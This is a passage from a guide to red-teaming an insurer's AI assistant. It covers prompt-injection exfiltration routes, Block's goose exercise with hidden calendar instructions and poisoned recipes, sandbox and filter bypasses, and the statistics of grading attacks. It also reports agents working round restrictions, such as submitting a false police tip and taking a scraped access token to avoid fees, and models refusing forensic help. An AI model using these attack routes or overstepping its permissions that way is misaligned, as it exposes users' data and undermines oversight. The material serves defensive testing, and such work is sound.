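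The image route resembles those used in other attacks. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the data travelled to the attacker's server through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. EchoLeak used a Teams service as the relay, and SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in June 2026, also used Bing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how one click on a genuine microsoft.com address could expose emails, calendar entries and files. A list of safe sites offers little protection if one of them will forward requests to any other site. Testers who find such a list should check each site on it for functions that fetch an address supplied by a visitor.

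Ratings for SearchLeak also differed. Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click, but the National Vulnerability Database assumed no interaction and scored it 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. Varonis called it critical.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which a malicious document opens a live channel into an employee's Copilot session. Lahav works for Rubrik, another security vendor. The attacker could send prompts, read the answers and decide what to ask next, whereas the EchoLeak email had to specify in advance what to look for. A threat model is therefore too optimistic if it assumes that one planted document can leak only one secret.

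The other case, ShadowLeak, involved ChatGPT's Deep Research tool connected to a user's Gmail. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the company's own browser and device monitoring might never detect it. Testers should therefore check whether data reaches a server they control.

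### Testing the claimant's letter

The insurer's testers can now plan the test of the threat they ranked first, a claimant's letter with a hidden instruction. They write a letter that asks for an image from their own test server, with a nonsense word at the end of the address. A handler then asks the assistant for a summary. For each attempt, the testers record how far the letter got:

- **Its text is in the logged prompt.** This is enough to disprove the insurer's assumption.
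- **The reply contains the image address.** The model followed the outsider's instruction, whether or not the image loaded.
- **The nonsense word is in the test server's log.** Data can leave the company by this route.

An attempt that stops at the first stage could go further with different wording or after a model update, so the testers should test the display separately. On the staging copy, the developers insert a reply containing an image and a link, without using the model, and the testers check whether the application loads or shows them. The testers should repeat this in the browser, on the phone and in the mail program, since each may use different code to display the reply. The mailbox connector needs its own tests because it could send a claims file directly.

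### How well current models resist

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The best recent figures are for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

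Older figures show roughly how much has changed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reported on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives that model's results against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's defences.

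| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
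| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

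The Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 may come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is rough, but the drop from about a third with ten attempts to 2% with fifteen is probably real progress. The rows for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6% depending on what the model was doing, so a rate quoted without its setting leaves out most of the information.

The definition of the 0.41% figure also matters. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

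OpenAI's results show why a company should look for figures on indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks arrived directly in the chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. Instructions planted in a claimant's letter would reach the system as outside content.

These figures go out of date quickly. The system card for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has its own section on injection in agents, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company should use the card for the exact model it runs. If it bought its assistant, it may first have to ask the supplier which model the assistant uses.

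*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

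The competition averaged about 21,000 attempts per model, so even at a 0.5% success rate, participants broke through the most resistant model roughly a hundred times if they spread their attempts evenly. That rate averages skilled participants with beginners, so a good attacker would presumably do better.

### Why a low rate does not stop a persistent attacker

A fixed set of injections measures resistance only to the attacks in it. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier for catching injections because it did not resemble those the classifier could detect. Google DeepMind therefore tests Gemini continuously with attacks that adapt to its defences, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. Even zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% in scenarios of the same kind, and would not measure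 the rate in other kinds.

The attacker also chooses where to attack. If an assistant resists instructions in documents but not in calendar invitations, its average resistance across the two is irrelevant to an attacker who can send an invitation. Attack strategies found by He and Zharmagambetov worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker who finds one good method may not need to start again for each target.

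Repeated attempts help an attacker less than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. At 4.7% per attempt, at least one of a hundred independent attempts against Opus 4.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%, apparently because attacks almost never work in some scenarios. That is still a high risk for the company, and a claimant can easily send another letter.

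To check whether anyone at the insurer would notice a hundred strange letters, the testers can send a few dozen failed attempts from one address and see whether anybody reacts. But a careful attacker would practise elsewhere and send the insurer only the letter that worked. Anyone can rent the same model, and a criminal can buy a subscription to the same office assistant and try letters on it for weeks.

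Google and OpenAI do not expect to eliminate indirect prompt injection soon. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Opus 5's browser results are the best evidence against this pessimism, but they cover only that model's use in a browser.

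Published rates are a good reason to prefer one model over another. In its threat model, though, the insurer should assume that some letter will eventually succeed, and work out what the assistant could read and send then. If a finance clerk asks for a summary of that letter while the "claims support" setting is still wrong, the material within the assistant's reach includes 12,000 medical reports.

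## Testing agents that run code and use tools

The insurer's assistant can send mail, change tickets and run scripts, so testers need to know what the model could do with each tool if it followed the wrong instructions. They can find out much of this without writing a prompt.

### Permissions wider than the task

An agent uses either the credentials of the employee it is working for or those of a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If the agent uses an employee's credentials, an attacker who controls it can do only what that employee could do, although the records will probably attribute the attacker's actions to the employee. A service account often has broader rights because it has to work for everybody, and an employee with few rights may be able to use those broader rights through the agent.

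The insurer's testers compare what each tool needs to do with what its credentials allow. The mailbox connector needs to read mail and send replies, but it can also delete messages and set up automatic forwarding. The ticketing tool has a worse problem, because the assistant's service account can approve tickets, and the IT department opens restricted folders to staff whose tickets are approved. A temporary worker could ask the assistant to request access to the personnel files and then to approve the request. Because retrieval follows folder permissions, it would then show the worker all the personnel files.

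Testers should call each tool directly with the agent's credentials, using test records. If they instead ask the model to delete a message and it declines, they learn only how it behaved that one time, and the credentials can still be used to delete mail. The company's logs can also help identify unnecessary permissions, since the agent probably doesn't need one it hasn't used for three months.

Good figures on excessive permissions are hard to find. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the identities of software and AI agents, cites a SailPoint survey in which 80% of organisations reported that agents had acted beyond their intended scope, sometimes by revealing credentials. SailPoint sells software for managing access, and "beyond intended scope" could cover anything from an unintended calendar entry to a leaked password.

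### Code that the model writes

The insurer has a script runner because a program is more reliable than a language model at long calculations. NVIDIA finds that developers may first add one to draw charts, then extend it to arithmetic, database queries and data analysis. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the program, and if the program is poorly isolated from the application, they may gain control of the application and everything it can reach. NVIDIA's red team considers this one of the most serious problems it keeps finding.

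Its preferred remedy is to stop running the model's code. Instead, the application identifies the action requested in the model's reply and matches it to a fixed list of functions that developers have approved. If most of the insurer's scripts add up a column or count claims by month, a dozen functions could replace them. A hidden instruction in a letter might still make the model choose the wrong column, but it could not make the application reveal its keys. The functions also need careful design, because one that sends a file to any address would bring back much of the danger.

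When work is too varied for a fixed list, NVIDIA recommends running the code in a sandbox and warns against relying on a filter that looks for dangerous code. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains why, using one of the company's internal analytics tools as an example. The tool used PandasAI, a software library that turns questions about data into Python programs. PandasAI screened the programs before running them, but the testers got past the screening by reaching unapproved functions through approved libraries.

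The history of the repair is a good argument against filters. An outside researcher publicly reported an issue in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first fix in July. On 20 November they confirmed that the fix stopped the original demonstration attack, and five days later NVIDIA sent them a new one that bypassed it. The maintainers have since added a check by a language model, which NVIDIA also expects attackers to bypass, and an extension that runs the code in a container, separate from the application.

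Like the insurer's planned test, NVIDIA's published demonstration runs without the model. A few lines of code replace it and always return the harmful program, so the result won't change if a later model behaves better.

The insurer's testers had already planned harmless scripts that try to read a marked file outside the runner and to contact a test server. They add a script that looks for keys in the runner's settings and one that runs until something stops it. They also have one employee's script leave a file behind and another employee's script look for it, because NVIDIA advises isolating every run separately. The runner fails only the server test, because a developer had opened its network connection to install a library and never closed it.

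Restricting the connection to a few approved addresses would help, but such a list can allow more than it appears to. InfoQ (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with access to only a selected folder. A malicious file could make the agent upload the folder's contents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The destination check allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the credentials issued for that session. Testers should therefore try to send data to a second account at every approved service, including the company's own cloud storage provider.

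### Operation Pale Fire

Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, has published an account of a red-team exercise against its own AI agent, goose. Block's staff use goose for programming and other tasks, and it can run commands on a laptop and connect to other software through MCP. The red team aimed to start from outside the company and get a program running on an employee's laptop, according to Conference Intel's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, a summary of a talk by Block's offensive security team. Block's own account, also titled *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, describes three campaigns, two of which failed.

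The team first searched the connections that staff used most for one that would show the model text from outsiders. It chose Google Calendar because invitations from outside the company appeared on employees' main calendars. The team hid an instruction in the invitations using characters that people can't see but models can read. If an employee asked goose about the day's meetings, goose would read the instruction and might fetch a program from the team's server. The program imitated a common type of data-stealing malware so the exercise would also test Block's defenders.

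Google limited the team to about 50 invitations a day. The team hadn't noticed this limit in rehearsal because it doesn't apply to invitations sent within one organisation. After roughly five days, none of the invitations had led to a request to the server.

For the second campaign, the team used recipes, which are files that package instructions and settings so that colleagues can repeat a task. goose added a recipe's text to its system prompt, where it had more influence than a calendar entry, and did little to show users what the text contained. The team invited people to an online meeting, presented slides as if for an internal training session, and guided the attendees through running a poisoned recipe. Several requests reached the team's server, but a typo in the hidden instruction kept the program from running.

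In the third campaign, the team contacted goose's developers through public channels and, as a pretext, reported a bug in how recipes handled Arabic text. One team member knew right-to-left text well enough to make the report convincing. An employee ran the recipe while trying to reproduce the bug, and the program started on the employee's laptop.

Block's monitoring detected suspicious behaviour shortly afterwards. The detection and response team isolated the affected environment, then worked with the attackers to trace the events from the instruction given to goose to the activity on the laptop.

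Other accounts of the exercise differ from Block's. ZenML's *Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering* says both the calendar invitations and the recipes ran code on laptops, whereas Block reports a single compromise, through a recipe. ZenML also dates the exercise to 2024, before Block released goose publicly, but Block's account implies goose was already public. The date affects how far the results apply today, because newer models are harder to deceive.

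### What the failed campaigns teach

None of the roughly 250 invitations succeeded, but a run of failures that long would still happen about 8% of the time if each invitation had an independent 1% chance of working. Many of the invitations also probably never reached the model. For one to reach it, the employee had to open goose and ask about the calendar that day, and the calendar connection had to return the right event. During the campaign, an update to that connection often made it fetch the wrong dates. Block doesn't report how many invitations reached a prompt, so we can't tell from its figures how often a model read the instruction and ignored it.

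Block's staff could also choose among many models from different vendors. An instruction that the team had tuned for one model might fail on another, even one from the same vendor. The rest of the prompt also varied with which connections an employee had switched on and how full the calendar was. Even on one laptop, the same instruction could work in the morning and fail in the afternoon. Testers who succeed on their own machine should repeat the attack on several models, with realistic unrelated content in the prompt, before they estimate how dangerous it is.

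This variety made the attack harder, but it would be a mistake to list it as a control in the threat model. A patient attacker can write a version for each popular model, and the company would unintentionally lose this protection if it later moved all its staff to one model to save money.

Most of the attack had worked before the typo stopped it, since employees had joined a stranger's meeting and run a stranger's file. If a report recorded only whether the laptop was compromised, this campaign would count as a success for the defence. The insurer's testers avoid this by recording how far each attempt got, as they did with the claimant's letter.

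The switch from invitations to recipes suggests that testers who are short of time should first find out who can write the shared workflows, templates and tool descriptions that an application puts into the system prompt. Text placed there is a more dependable route for an attack than text the model may or may not read.

Block made these changes after the exercise:

- Google Calendar now shows an outside invitation on an employee's main calendar only if the sender is known or the employee has acknowledged the invitation.
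- goose displays a recipe's instructions when someone loads it.
- goose removes invisible characters from recipes.
- goose includes an early version of a detector for prompt injection.
- Block's defenders collect more data on agents, compare it with events on the laptop, and have written steps for investigating attacks on AI systems.

Block concludes that no single control would have prevented the attack. Isolation might have come close, since a sandbox without the laptop's files and passwords would have left the program little to steal. But a coding agent needs access to code, and developers tend to keep a lot of valuable things near it. Displaying the recipe's instructions protects users less than it appears to, because it depends on people reading them. The team's victim was handling a bug report from a stranger and still ran the file.

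### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage while trying to complete an ordinary task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four categories: Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in their page-fetching tool. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than those in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests.

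One of them began when Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed, according to Stan's *Anthropic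 says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

The instructions for the web-page task listed the harmful actions their writer could think of. A list of permitted actions is safer because it also excludes actions nobody thought of. That list has to be enforced by software as well as stated in the prompt. The insurer could provide a browsing tool that only reads pages, and a separate tool for each form the work requires. Developers can enforce most of this by blocking the kind of web request that normally submits data, although some badly built sites also change records when a visitor opens a link.

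Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Bot Mutiny describes one case in which Claude Mythos 5 was working on statistics for an Anthropic researcher and came to a database that a state agency charges to use. The model took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and ran its queries for free. A similar shortcut at the insurer would breach privacy. For example, a handler might ask for a report that the assistant has no permission to open, and the assistant might find a colleague's password in an old ticket and use it.

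To test this safely, testers can give the assistant a task it can't complete with its own permissions, leave a marked, harmless credential in a ticket it will read, and watch for attempts to log in with it. They should run the task many times, with different wording and some pressure to finish, because a single run in which the assistant stops and reports the obstacle is weak evidence.

This behaviour is rare relative to the amount of work models do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that monitoring found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, where a completion is one reply or step. If each of the insurer's 5,000 daily questions took ten steps, that limit would still allow up to five cases a day. The real number could be far lower, since Anthropic's figure is an upper limit and claims handling gives an agent fewer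 opportunities than programming does. But the figure includes only the cases that monitoring detected.

### What an audit can check

An auditor could have found the gap in the web-page instructions by reading them, without running an agent. For the insurer's assistant, the auditor starts with the permissions and asks who approved each one, for which task, and when it expires. The auditor often learns that a developer needed the permission during the trial.

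Approval steps, where the assistant pauses for a person to agree to an action, also need testing. The application should enforce the pause, because the model may not follow a prompt instruction to ask first. The person should also see exactly what they are approving. For "send reply to claimant", that includes the address and the attachment, and testers should try changing both after approval to see whether the application detects the change. They should also check the logs for how long people take to decide. If a handler approves 80 actions a day, each within a second of the request, the approval step provides no protection.

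An auditor should ask where all the logs are and how long the company keeps them. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of relevant ones, and the company did not find a fourth break-in, which dated from January, until August. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found nothing else as serious.

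The insurer's auditor tests the logs by picking 20 changes that the assistant made in the ticketing system and trying to trace each back to the question that caused it, the documents the assistant had read, and the person who approved it. This can reveal actions that are missing from the assistant's own log, which an auditor could not find by starting with that log.

Finally, testers check whether anyone can stop a run. They start a long task on the staging copy, use the company's stop control, and watch the tools rather than the chat window, because the conversation may end while a script keeps running or outgoing messages wait in a queue. The agent's access token may also remain valid, which would let another process keep using it. The person on duty overnight needs both permission to stop the agent and instructions for doing so.

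Some of this can be automated. After its models escaped their intended limits, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or leave a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier in an office might block any message that would send a medical report outside the company.

### Testing whether anyone notices

Block's team ran three campaigns to give the defenders one incident to detect. A company that mainly wants to test its defenders can skip the break-in and assume that the attacker already controls the agent. At the insurer, the testers replace the model on one test account with a script that calls the model's tools in a fixed order. This takes about a day, and they can repeat the test at different hours and with different actions.

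Testers have to choose the actions carefully. Block's program behaved like common malware, which many security products already look for, so catching it is good evidence about ordinary laptop monitoring. It is weaker evidence about attacks that use only the agent's permitted tools, because each step may resemble normal work. Block saw a need for better visibility into how agents interact with the machines they run on.

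The insurer therefore tries three scenarios, using marked records and test addresses. The third has no attacker.

| What the agent does | First alert | Time until someone stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A script contacts an unknown server | After 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| The assistant emails a marked claims file to an outside address | None | Testers end the exercise after two days |
| The assistant closes 60 test tickets by mistake | None, but a manager complains after 5 hours | 6 hours |

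The alert is some comfort, but the 40 minutes are a bigger concern. The analyst on duty saw the alert quickly and disabled the employee's login, but the agent had its own token and kept working. The email went unnoticed because handlers send claims files to outside doctors and lawyers all day. To detect it, the insurer would need to compare the recipient with the people named in the claim. The tickets showed a gap in responsibility, since the security team considered the problem a software fault and the software team had nobody on call.

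A few people should know about such an exercise in advance, including someone who can call it off before the defenders shut down a real system or phone the police. If the defenders also know, the test can show whether their tools produce an alert, but not whether anyone would have acted on it without advance warning. The defenders should get the full timeline afterwards, because comparing it with what they saw is part of the value of the exercise.

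Detectors need testing on harmless activity too. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's new safeguards blocked every case from its October disclosure in a test, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. The safeguards could do worse on unfamiliar behaviour, and a detector that blocks everything would have got the same result. The insurer can run a proposed detector over a week of ordinary logs and count the false alarms. If two analysts have to handle 200 a day, they will soon start closing alerts unread.

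The response plan may also depend on AI models that refuse to help during an incident. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that in July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help a New York start-up with a forensic analysis because of their restrictions on hacking-related requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. The insurer's analysts can try their usual model on the logs from the three scenarios before an incident occurs. If it refuses to read them, the analysts have time to arrange an alternative and to decide whether they may give the alternative model a log full of medical reports.

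## Deciding whether a finding is real and how serious it is

The insurer's testers have now sent the claimant's letter to the staging copy 50 times, starting a new conversation each time. The nonsense word reached their test server in three attempts, so an outsider's letter can cause the system to send data out of the company. The testers still need to know how often this would happen and how urgently the insurer should act.

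### What 50 attempts can establish

A language model usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so the same letter can produce different replies. If the testers had sent the letter only once, they would probably have seen it fail and moved on, or, if it had succeeded, they might have told the insurer that the attack always works.

Three successes in 50 is a rate of 6%. The exact 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, is about 1% to 17%. To succeed once, a claimant would need an average of 100 letters at 1% and about six at 17%.

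The testers also try a second letter, which tells the assistant to email them a claims file. None of 50 attempts succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is just under 6%. That value is the one-sided 95% upper bound, so the second letter could still work nearly as often as the first appeared to.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. Kaur works for APIsec, a testing firm, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

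Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. Seeing no successes in 520 attempts shifts the odds between a 1% and a 0.5% success rate about fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If both rates are ten times smaller, the same result changes the odds by less than a quarter. A test of this size is therefore much better at excluding common failures than rare ones. Kaur adds that, at the higher rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single success. That is true only for estimating how often the attack succeeds, not for deciding whether it is possible.

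A failed attack is also uninformative if it would have failed against a defenceless system. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a vulnerable system and 10% of the time against a sound one, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both, its failure would leave the odds unchanged. The insurer's testers can check this by sending the second letter to a copy of the system with the safeguards switched off. If the letter fails there too, its original failure is not evidence that the safeguards work.

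### When attempts are not independent

An attack with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the 2% is an average over 50 letters, one of which always works while the other 49 never do. A claimant who picks one letter at random and sends it 100 times then has a 2% chance of success, while one who sends each letter once is certain to succeed.

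Testers can accidentally run attempts that aren't independent. If they set the model to choose the most likely fragment every time, 50 attempts with the same letter are nearly one attempt repeated. The same happens if the application stores the first reply and returns it again. Within one conversation, earlier attempts influence later ones because the model reads its earlier replies.

Testers should therefore list results for each letter as well as in total. If they had tried five letters ten times each and all three successes had come from one letter, the useful result would be 3 in 10 for that letter, and the interval for all 50 attempts would be misleading.

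### What someone else needs to repeat the attack

RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a consultancy's guide, complains that much of what firms sell as AI red teaming is a demonstration: one prompt that worked once, on one build, under conditions nobody wrote down. Nobody can run such a test again to see whether a repair has held. For the claimant's letter, the testers should keep:

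- the exact version of the model and the date, since a supplier may update a rented model without changing its name
- the settings, including the temperature (which controls how random the replies are), the maximum length of a reply and any automatic retries
- the complete logged prompt, with the system prompt, retrieved passages and earlier messages
- the account, its permissions, the tools that were switched on and anything in the assistant's memory
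- the rule for counting a success, and the version of any program that applied it
- every attempt, including the failures, with the full reply and all tool calls

Even with a perfect record of the attack, an engineer who tries the letter once will most likely see nothing happen and may close the finding as a mistake. If the attack succeeds 6% of the time, the engineer needs 49 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and 299 attempts if it succeeds 1% of the time.

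The testers can check part of the finding without waiting for the model to produce the reply again. They can save one of the three successful replies and insert it into the chat window, as they planned to do when testing the display. If the browser requests the image every time, the engineer can reproduce that defect on demand, and only the model's part in the attack still depends on chance.

### Mistakes by automated graders

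The insurer's testers can count successes by searching their server's log for a nonsense word. Many tests have no such marker, so somebody has to read each reply and decide whether the model did what the attacker wanted. When there are thousands of replies, testers usually give this job to another language model, called the grader.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 replies and the same instructions. The graders had to label each reply to a harmful request as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share of replies labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders. Depending on which grader's figure a buyer saw, they could have concluded that the tested model was nearly safe or that it complied about a quarter of the time.

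On a second set of 900 replies, a small grader called Llama-3.1-8B marked none as compliant, while the study's reference grader marked 128. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were plain refusals that both recognised. A grader can therefore have high overall agreement and still miss every case of the outcome that matters. Many of the attacks framed a harmful request as fiction or history, and Bin Safi thinks the small graders misclassified this framing as evasion.

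A quick check is to print how many replies received each label. If a grader labels 180 replies as evasions and none as compliance, someone should read the evasions. Leaving out the three worst graders reduced the gap between the highest and lowest counts from about 25-fold to twofold on the first set. A larger grader isn't always stricter, though. In one family of models, the 21-billion-parameter version labeled slightly more replies as compliance than the 117-billion-parameter version did.

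*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a grader with a person who labelled 618 replies without seeing its verdicts. When the grader reported a successful attack, the person agreed 85% of the time, but the grader caught only 69% of the successes the person found. Most of the replies were ones the grader had found difficult, so it probably does better on ordinary ones. The grader had judged each reply five times, and where its votes were split, its final verdict agreed with the person's no more often than chance. Split votes are therefore a good way to choose which replies people should read.

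Human raters also disagree with each other. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of raters gave the same label to 85% of replies in one set and 79% in the other.

The effect of grading errors on a success rate follows from a short formula in Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures as successes. The measured success rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false. When successes are rare, a person should check every recorded success and a sample of the recorded failures.

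Exact markers can also produce false positives. If the assistant warns the handler that a letter contains a strange instruction and quotes the nonsense word, a program that searches replies for that word would count the attack as successful, even though the model did not follow the instruction. Checking the server's log avoids this mistake.

### When two success rates can be compared

Vendors often claim that their product halves the attack success rate, and companies use published rates to choose between models. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that such comparisons are valid only if both rates estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately.

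A published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B reported success rates of 89% and 31%. But the more successful method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one, while the other method got a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

The researchers tested repetition alone by sending plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model and sampling 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different graders, but most of the other jailbreaks did worse than repetition.

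In the researchers' tests, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most temperature settings, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. The added randomness gave some previously hopeless requests a small chance of success and made others less likely to work. A company that tests single replies could therefore raise the temperature and see no change in its results, even though a persistent attacker would now succeed more often.

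Attack success rates depend on what counts as an attempt. In a public challenge it ran with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan divided the number of successful attacks by the number of chats. If a typical chat contains five messages, a tester who counts each message as an attempt would report about a fifth of that rate from the same results.

A test can also overstate risk if its questions ask for things the system is allowed to provide. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which Chouldechova and colleagues considered permissible under the providers' policies. Answering it raises the success rate without revealing a defect. The insurer could make the same mistake by counting a "leak" whenever the assistant quotes a file that the handler is allowed to open.

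A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same grader scores both, because the grader may make different errors on each. In the researchers' example, the true success rate is 50% on both systems, and the grader is right about 80% of replies from each. But it reports a success rate of 60% for the first system, where most of its errors are false alarms, and 46% for the second, where most are missed successes. Auditors should therefore measure the grader's rates of false alarms and missed successes separately for each system.

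To choose between two models, the insurer can run both on its own letters, with the same permissions and the same number of attempts, and have a person check a sample of the grading for each. It should run enough attempts to tell a real difference from chance, since three successes in 50 for one model and one in 50 for the other could easily be chance.

### What severity scores measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the questions cover where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. They also cover how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability, with separate answers for the flawed system and for other systems. OWASP considers this separation particularly useful for agents, because an attack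 on an agent can spread through its tools.

CVSS leaves out much of what the insurer's testers measured. It records whether an attack may need several tries, but not how often it succeeds, so a 6% success rate and a 60% rate get the same score. Losing 12 medical reports and losing 12,000 can both count as "high" damage to confidentiality. The scheme also assumes an attacker, so it is a poor fit for accidents such as the wrongly refused flood claim.

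Nagaraja and Bahsi scored their attack paths with CVSS 3.1. OWASP warns that scores from CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 aren't directly comparable, so a report needs to name the version it used.

OWASP's own proposal is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), whose version 0.8 appeared in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Assessors give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features:

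- acting without human approval
- breadth and power of tools
- control through natural language
- use of surrounding context
- unpredictability
- opacity, meaning how hard its decisions are to trace
- memory
- ability to change identity
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

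The threat multiplier is 1 if criminals already use the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the threat is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

### Scoring the claimant's letter twice

To score the finding with CVSS, the testers record that the attacker works over a network, needs no account and may have to try several times. The handler has to ask for a summary but do nothing unusual. The testers rate the damage to confidentiality as high because the attack could reach every claims file that the handler can open. They treat the assistant and its documents as one system and record no other damage. These ratings give a score of 6.0.

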